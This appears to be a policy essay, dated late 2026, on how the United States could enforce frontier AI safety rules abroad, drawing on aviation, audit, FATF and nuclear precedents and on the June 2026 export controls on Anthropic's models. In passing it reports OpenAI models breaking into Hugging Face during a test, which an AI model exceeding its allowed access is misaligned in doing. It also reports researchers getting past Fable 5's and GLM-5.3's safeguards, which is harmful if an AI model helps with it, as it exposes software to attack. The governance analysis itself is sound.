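| Trager and colleagues | States, through an international organisation | The organisation, which assesses countries | Countries, which then regulate developers | Export markets and AI hardware |
| O'Keefe | Member states together | Inspectors and other members | Member states | Chips, cloud computing and models |
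| Altman | A US-led forum | Experts working with the forum | Countries and companies | Frontier models |
| Hassabis | A US body under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies | Developers of frontier models from any country | The US market |
| Amodei: regulator | The US government | An agency or authorised private evaluators | Developers above a compute threshold | Permission to release |
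| Amodei: coalition | Democracies, by coordination | Each member's regulators | Member states | Chips and chipmaking machines |

Appeals get little attention in these plans. Hassabis does not explain how a developer could contest a failed test. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions but names no court or panel to provide them. O'Keefe expects members to want procedures that restrain the most powerful states. If the Standards Body also copied FINRA's appeals process, a developer could appeal to a federal agency and then to the courts. That might take far too long, since a model could become obsolete during a six-month court case.

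### What Washington did with the plans

Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration for months before he published his essay. He told Axios that he was hearing "very positive" noises and wanted the body to start work before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for the same type of regulator, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

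The White House was already divided. In May, the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, persuaded Trump to scrap a planned executive order that would have put models through an extended government review. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that this surprised and displeased Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could cripple the banking system. The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

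By September, Bessent sounded warier of the companies. "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation," he told a House committee, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He also called for more open models. A regulator funded by the large labs would be hard to reconcile with that position, though it could be possible if the labs had no say in its standards.

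Trump then chose self-regulation. "They're going to police themselves," he said after six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although the text leaves open whether its measures could become law. Elon Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than grading only their own.

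In October the president also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. The report is therefore due in early February 2027. The White House does not appear to have formally adopted or rejected the FINRA-style regulator, but Hassabis's target of starting this year now looks unachievable.

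Altman's proposed forum has made no more progress. Trump has rejected global control of AI, and a forum that restrained American laboratories would closely resemble that. Amodei's proposed regulator would require an act of Congress, and the closest measure under discussion is the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act.

### From testing models to limiting the pace

Testing a model before release does not prevent accidents during development. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the harm did not depend on anyone buying them.

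The incident helped change Amodei's mind about how much regulation AI needs. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check how it trains and uses models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

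Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require these evaluators, along with risk assessments, tests and audits. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without restraint, and pace frontier AI development as a whole.

The evaluators may be the most useful part for an international enforcer, because they could see a secret training run or a skipped test, which chip sales records can't show. But a company or country has to let them in, and it is hard to imagine a company in Beijing giving American evaluators staff passes. A Chinese institute might do the job if both sides trusted its reports.

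OpenAI made its own proposal in two stages. On 22 November, Pachocki called for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked other leading developers to join them in preferring no superintelligence to one that ends human control.

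Models process text in small pieces called tokens. If a model assigns the N correct tokens in a test text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N). A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that assigns each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain value.

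Perplexity is a single number, so it is easier to agree on than a long list of dangerous skills. But developers would have to measure it on the same text, keep that text out of their training data, and adjust for differences in how models divide words. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which would address some of these problems.

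The proposal includes no penalty. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to improve safety and security, and it cites the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards. A promise between companies would reduce that disadvantage only if all the important rivals made it and kept it. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei likewise expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

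By early December the limits were still a proposal. To make access conditional on them, a government would have to require them by law and deny chips or customers to any developer that exceeded them.

### Would the companies write their own rules?

Critics of the three company plans warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. They argue that expensive safety tests would protect the largest developers from competition. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

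The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

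Industry funding makes the problem worse. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA reserves a majority of its board seats for public members, but even they can acquire interests in the industry over time.

Hassabis has partial answers. He would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and he told Axios that independent members should hold most of the board seats. The exemption would protect most small companies, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. But a start-up that catches up with the leading laboratories could still have to take tests they helped to write, because Hassabis wants the body to develop its first tests with their advice and write its own later.

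The content of the rules is therefore a bigger worry than the fees. For example, a standard could require developers to monitor users and withdraw a model if something went wrong. That sounds reasonable, but no open-weight model could meet it. The standard would eliminate the closed developers' cheapest competitors, even if it never mentioned open weights.

The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that only neutral funders pay for writing the standards, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would make it harder for companies to capture the standard-setting process, though most experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them.

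The companies' warnings could be true even though the companies stand to gain from regulation. The US government's testing centre, which had no competing model to sell, rated the hacking skills of GLM-5.3 highly. But suspicion about the companies' motives matters more abroad than in the US, because a French or Korean developer that fails an American test will ask who paid for it.

### Foreign governments and unfinished tests

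Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. At Évian, Hassabis asked for a US-led body that would work in "close cooperation with the international democratic community", according to Brookings. In his essay, he calls the American effort a starting point for shared standards but mentions no board seats for foreign governments. Their companies would therefore have to follow the rules long before those governments had a vote on them.

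Washington could reduce the resentment by accepting other countries' tests. If Britain's AISI had already examined a model, the American body could rely on its results, and American developers could expect the same treatment abroad. The Toda Peace Institute goes further and wants a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition to have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. That would answer the objection about legitimacy but bring back the delays that a single enforcer was meant to avoid.

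Sharing the work would not make the tests more reliable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks soon become too easy, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate describes a system only as it was when tested, though its developer may change it the next day.

A test for dangerous models can block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 4 of 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 5% of safe ones. On average, it blocks 3.6 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones, so more than half of the developers penalized have done nothing wrong. A stricter test would catch more dangerous models but also block more safe ones. A quick appeal process is therefore essential, especially for foreign developers.

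Hassabis would update the tests about every three months and eventually keep the questions secret, so that developers couldn't train for them. The gap between open and closed models is wider on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests he is right to worry about this. But a foreign company can't prepare for or challenge a test it has never seen. A Standards Body could publish a syllabus and old tests but not the next test, as schools do with exams.

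Testing also requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a June proposal for compulsory evaluation by the same federal testing centre. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the centre's staff and tools. A deadline is still sensible, because without one an understaffed centre could delay every model indefinitely. But a worldwide rule would also cover foreign models, and the centre would need more staff to test them.

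### Chinese developers and open weights

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* objects that it is unclear why Chinese companies would heed an American standards body. Hassabis answers that they would want to belong. He would give the title of "Frontier Lab" to any organisation whose models scored highly enough. "I think that's a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have," he told Axios.

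Offering certification in exchange for compliance might work on a company that wants to sell to foreign banks or hospitals, which could insist on certified models. But Chinese developers can already get recognition without the US government's help. Artificial Analysis ranks their models alongside American ones and doesn't ask companies to give unreleased models to US national laboratories. Beijing might forbid Chinese companies to do that, and few American companies would give their unreleased models to a Chinese government laboratory.

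The American market gives somewhat more leverage. If the rule covered American cloud companies as well as developers, those companies would have to stop hosting uncertified Chinese models, and the models' developers would lose customers and publicity. Hosts in other countries could still offer the models.

Chips are the strongest incentive the United States could offer, but Amodei's proposed coalition would mainly use them to keep China out. He would eventually welcome less natural partners that met the coalition's standards. Those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, so China's government would have to change how it rules before its developers gained anything from testing their models. A narrower offer, such as a fixed number of chips in exchange for inspections and tests, would give Chinese developers a reason to comply much sooner.

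Amodei would probably reply that the chips would strengthen an authoritarian state at the worst possible time. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be helpless against the leader, so he sees keeping the lead as a matter of safety. His position is coherent, but it rules out the best offer Washington could make. His later plan combines safety talks with China and continued export controls, so the United States would have to offer something else, such as restraint in return for Chinese restraint.

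Conditional access is difficult to apply to open-weight models even if their developers cooperate. In July, Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. His framework would test open models before release, like any other frontier model. But the last step of conditional access, reviewing a certificate and withdrawing it if necessary, does not work once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

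The tester would have to get the decision right the first time and assume that users will get past the safeguards, as researchers did with GLM-5.3. A closed model with strong hacking skills could pass because its maker filters requests, while an open model with the same skills would fail. The open model's developer could then give up the certificate and publish anyway, unless it still needed something the United States could withhold.

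## Earlier cases of one state enforcing rules abroad

The United States has often made foreigners follow rules by threatening to withhold something they wanted, such as new air routes or access to investors. It has also failed, most importantly in 1946, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Some AI proposals borrow from the successes. Amodei models his domestic AI regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also rates aviation regulators in other countries.

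### Rating foreign aviation regulators

Before a foreign airline can fly its own planes to the United States, the FAA checks whether the airline's home country supervises its airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, assessors evaluate the country rather than individual airlines. They look at its ability to apply those standards, including its laws, its technical staff and how it resolves safety problems.

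Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1. If a country falls to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines can no longer sell seats on those flights under their own codes. The FAA has no direct authority over foreign airlines or their governments, as an American official acknowledged to the Flight Safety Foundation, so these limits are its main leverage.

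The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, after a reassessment that began the previous October (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021)). Mexico's transport ministry promised to regain the top rating within four months, according to Mexico News Daily, but a year later a former aviation official said the authorities had done nothing decisive. The FAA sent teams of experts several times to help, and restored the rating in September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)).

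Mexican airlines lost business in the meantime. Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) calculates that their share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% to about 27%. In Courthouse News' *FAA restores Mexico's top air safety rating* (2023), Rogelio Rodríguez, a Mexican aviation lawyer, gave a much larger drop, from about 35% to between 16% and 18%, and called the downgrade "a protectionist measure for the American market". That charge is hard to dismiss because American airlines did benefit. But Mexico had failed to meet ICAO's standards, not American ones, and the United States helped it meet them.

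The programme as a whole looks successful. In the early 1990s the FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators it assessed, and by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). These figures somewhat overstate the programme's success because a country that gives up doesn't count as a failure. The FAA removes a country from its list if the country's airlines have no flights or ticket-sharing deals with the United States and its regulator has little contact with the FAA.

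ICAO's own audits probably deserve some of the credit too. ICAO launched compulsory audits of its members in January 1999. Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008) reports that the United States had urged it to create the programme. The United States must undergo the audits as well. AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure* reports that ICAO assigned 12 auditors from ten countries to one U.S. audit, which had 790 questions.

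Banning an unsafe airline from the United States keeps it from crashing in an American city, but banning a dangerous AI model doesn't stop attackers abroad from using it against Americans. The FAA can therefore tolerate a few countries that never comply, but an AI enforcer can't tolerate even one if it has a capable developer.

### Opening Chinese audit papers

Companies that sell shares in the United States must have an outside auditor check their accounts. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those auditors, including foreign ones. Most countries reached agreements with the board, but China, citing national security, refused full access for nearly 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and tried a pilot inspection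 programme in 2016, which ended in deadlock.

Congress then set a deadline in the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020. If China blocked the board from inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the company would lose the right to trade its shares in the United States. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, traded there. China signed an agreement on inspections on 26 August 2022, 20 months after the act became law.

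The PCAOB (2022) tested the agreement that autumn by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They chose two audit firms and examined eight audits, mostly of kinds China had previously withheld. The board reported that they saw every document they requested, unredacted, and could question anyone involved. In December the board withdrew its finding that China was obstructing inspections, but said it would reconsider at once if the obstruction resumed.

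The two governments described the deal differently, and neither published the text. The US government stressed that inspectors could choose any audit, while the Chinese government stressed that its officials would hand over the documents and take part in the interviews. A Chinese official also said that regulators from each country could inspect firms in the other, according to CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster. This vagueness probably helped, because Beijing could tell the Chinese public that the concession was an exchange between equals.

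The arrangement has lasted. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that the board's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai in October 2026, although Washington has been scrutinising the agreement more closely. The board has also punished firms. In July it revoked a Hong Kong auditor's registration over violations in six audits, according to *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026).

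The threat almost certainly mattered, because American regulators had asked for much the same access in 2013 and 2016, without a deadline, and did not get it. But two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including the oil giants Sinopec and PetroChina, announced that they would give up their New York listings and keep those in Hong Kong and mainland China, according to Dawn.

An AI inspection would require more than an audit inspection does. Audit papers describe completed business, so an inspector can still find what she needs months later. A safety inspector would have to see a model before its release, when it is among its developer's most valuable secrets and perhaps of military interest.

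### Lists that frighten banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its members agree on the standards and review one another, but the United States has unusual influence because so many international payments pass through American banks. Brookings suggests the FATF as a model for enforceable AI standards.

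The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) requires countries to make their banks identify customers and report suspicious transactions, among other things. A country that falls short but agrees to a plan to improve goes on the "grey list". The FATF puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list" and asks governments to take countermeasures against them.

The grey list carries no official sanctions, but it still makes banks wary of listed countries. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains that banks may react because they face more regulatory risk and because a listed country could later be moved to the black list. Pakistan joined the grey list in June 2018 and left in October 2022, after working through two plans with 34 items in total.

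Researchers disagree about how much the list costs a country. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found a large fall in money coming in from abroad. Sqope Intelligence (2023), a risk consultancy, puts the fall at about 7.6% of GDP, or about $1.5 billion for a $20 billion economy. It adds that listing may not be the cause, since the weaknesses that put a country on the list could also drive investors away. If so, the estimate is too high. Lagarda and Verastegui note that such estimates could also be too low, because firms may pull back while the FATF is still evaluating a country, and comparing the months just before and after listing would miss that part of the effect.

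Fear of being listed may matter as much as the economic harm listing causes. A study by La Trobe University (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups in some countries used the prospect of that harm to push their governments to comply. An outside threat works better when people inside the country also want the reform.

U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023), which focuses on sub-Saharan Africa, finds that listing has led to successful reforms but can also damage a country's economy and reputation. Some of the damage falls on people who have nothing to do with money laundering, because banks often find it cheaper to drop customers than to investigate them. Migrants may pay more to send money home, and charities may lose their accounts. Poor countries also have fewer lawyers and investigators to carry out the reforms. The United Arab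 Emirates, a rich financial centre, got off the grey list in about two years.

Chip sellers and cloud companies could apply AI rules to their customers, as banks do with the FATF's standards. Like banks, they would probably overreact, for example by refusing all customers in a country with a poor rating. The FATF can succeed even while a lot of money laundering continues, because blocking each illicit transaction does some good. But a single open-weight model that gets released can undo much of the benefit of stopping the others.

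### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. An expert group led by David Lilienthal had drafted the basis for the offer. The group saw no security in a ban that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods", as quoted by HistoryCentral. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the group wanted an international authority to work at the forefront of atomic research, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

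Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised US plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would control atomic energy from uranium mining onwards. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would hand over its bombs only in stages, as the controls came into force.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and set up controls later, and it would not give up its veto. Neither side changed its position in six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's history, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the American plan as a whole. They wanted to keep the bomb until controls worked, because their army was shrinking and Soviet troops remained in Europe. The Soviet Union abstained when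 the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have changed the outcome. Soviet documents show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, finds that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that the support may be fragile and cynical.

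The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave Washington little leverage. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb without American supplies, so it could refuse the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy without losing anything it already had. The United States has no monopoly on frontier AI models, but it can withhold chips that Chinese developers still use.

### A treaty, inspectors and suppliers

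The nuclear rules that governments eventually accepted required much less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons but obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Most of them had no bomb programme, so they gave up little by making this promise.

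Nuclear inspectors can measure what they are looking for. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. This works only where inspectors are allowed to look. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that agree to it.

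Nuclear suppliers also applied pressure. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, which is conditional access as defined above. In 2008 the group exempted India after pressure from Washington, which showed that a powerful member could still secure an exception for a country it favored.

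The United States also used its leverage directly. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. Washington threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors and warned that the purchase would damage the alliance, and Seoul dropped the plan in 1976. North Korea, which depended on the United States for very little, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

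It is still hard to punish a state that is willing to accept the consequences of breaking the rules. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries felt safe under American protection and never needed a bomb.

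A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be tracked, whereas stolen or published model weights are already the finished product.

### When enforcement has worked

Enforcement has worked best when the target couldn't easily replace what it stood to lose, the enforcer could detect breaches, other countries had helped write the standard, the demand was modest, and a target that improved could regain good standing. The table compares these cases with frontier AI as of December 2026.

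| Case | Hard to replace | Visible breach | Shared standard | Modest demand | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese audits | For most companies | Yes | No | Fairly | Yes |
| FATF lists | Yes | Mostly | Yes, among members | Less so for poor countries | Yes |
| Baruch Plan | No | Never tested | No | No | Never tested |
| Nuclear treaty and suppliers | For many countries | Mostly | Yes | For most countries | Yes |
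| Frontier AI | Chips, for now | Mainly for chip rules | No | Depends on the rule | Hardly any for Chinese developers |

Five well-known cases can't show exactly how much each condition matters, but a shared standard seems the least necessary. China let inspectors in under an American law it had no part in writing. Successes are harder to find where the target could do without what the enforcer withheld. Washington wanted the same thing from South Korea and North Korea, but only South Korea gave way.

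Frontier AI meets the first two conditions mainly for chips. It lacks a way for restricted parties to regain access, which the United States could create on its own. The FAA gives a downgraded country a list of problems to fix and reassesses it on request. Current chip policy offers Chinese AI developers nothing similar.

This kind of pressure also works slowly. Mexico needed more than two years to recover its FAA rating, and Pakistan needed more than four to leave the FATF's grey list. That is too slow to stop a particular model, since open-weight developers catch up within months. But the FAA and the FATF assess a country's supervision, and similar pressure could improve how a country supervises its AI developers, which would apply to every later model.

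How well the precedents fit depends on the rule. If Washington required data centres in Malaysia to check who rents their chips, the case would resemble aviation, because the data centres need American chips, the Malaysian government can inspect the centres, and the checks cost little. If Washington demanded that a laboratory in Beijing hand over its strongest unreleased model for testing by Americans, the laboratory would be giving up a valuable secret under a standard that China had no part in writing. It would have good reason to refuse and rely on Huawei's chips.

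## Whether others could trust the enforcer

The fifth premise of the argument for a single enforcer is that the US government would use its power for the purpose it announced. A developer that gives the government an unreleased model relies on this, as does a country that runs its hospitals on American AI. The best recent test came in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreigners, including those in allied countries, from using two AI models.

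### Legitimacy, commitment and arbitrary power

An enforcer has legitimacy if the people under its rules have good reason, apart from fear of punishment, to accept its right to decide. Enforcement can work without legitimacy, as when China let American inspectors into its audit firms. But an AI enforcer also needs help that it can't easily compel, such as a government's reports on the data centres in its country.

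A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because the promiser cannot break it or would lose by doing so. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England's kings could borrow far more after 1688 because they could no longer change the terms of their debts without Parliament's consent. Historians still disagree about how much of the increase this explains.

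In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit calls power arbitrary if its holder can use it at will, without having to answer to the people it affects. People under such power are dominated, he argues, even if the holder uses it well. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten but still has to watch the master's mood. Likewise, a country might get every chip and model it ordered and still be dominated if one official could stop the supply tomorrow without giving a reason. The domination is milder if the country can easily switch suppliers.

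Distrust also weakens the incentive to comply. In the earlier example of conditional access, a safety test cost a developer 2 and access was worth 5. Let a be the developer's chance of access if it passes the test and b its chance if it skips the test. The test is worth taking only if (a − b) × 5 > 2, so passing must raise the chance of access by more than 40 percentage points. That gap shrinks if Washington cuts off compliant developers for political reasons, which lowers a, or supplies careless ones for commercial reasons, which raises b.

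### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software flaws. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told Treasury Secretary Bessent about this, and that the government acted within about a day.

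At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. "Foreign person" included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some Anthropic staff. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

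Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official gave a somewhat different account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that the report of a bypass had alarmed the administration, that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

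On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on release protocols for these and future models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

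### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This is quick because the department doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But using export law to control who may use a model was new, as Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains.

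The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, but his order covered all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this mismatch odd. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

The order relied on the deemed-export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under that rule, if a company in California gives a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer, that counts as an export to India even though the design never leaves the state. The rule applies only when the company "releases" technology or source code, but someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

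The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether this is a release. In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as one, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

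Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible but unsettled. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would not justify blocking every foreign user unless Anthropic's filters did not work. A control on the weights alone would fit the law better, but it would barely affect customers and could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from helping to fix the problem.

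On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged all of them by one standard, and whether it had followed the interagency process that the emerging-technology statute requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

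No court has ruled on whether the export controls were lawful. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*), but dropped the case once the controls were lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Commerce can therefore try the same legal theory again, and an order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful. Challengers are also at a disadvantage because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency.

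### A precaution, or a warning to allies

Officials had reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. The warning came from Amazon, which profits from Anthropic's success but also builds its own models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable and that the government imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If he was right, waiting for a full review would have been reckless. The controls were temporary and ended after Anthropic improved its safeguards.

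Anthropic disputes that the danger was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later reported that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. It also said the government's own testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, but Rasser noted in late July that the technical details were still unclear and that it was also unclear whether any third party had checked them.

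The order was also poorly matched to the danger. American criminals could get around Fable 5's safeguards if other people could, yet Americans needed no licence. If the worry was Chinese military intelligence, there was little reason to cut off a British hospital. A blanket ban may have been the safest choice for the first few days, because spies can hide behind front companies in friendly countries, but that hardly explains why the ban lasted 18 days.

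Allies also had to wait longer than Americans. By 30 June Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations but was still negotiating access for its international partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The partners had been using the model to defend themselves, and nobody had accused them of breaking a rule, so they had nothing to correct.

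The order may have been both a sincere precaution and an exercise of arbitrary power. Even if the danger was as grave as Sacks said, allies learned that one department could cut them off within hours without having to show them its reasons.

### OpenAI's staggered launch

If safety was the motive, OpenAI should have faced similar limits on a similarly capable model, and to some extent it did. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to only about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to Android Authority's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said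 such a process should not become the long-term default.

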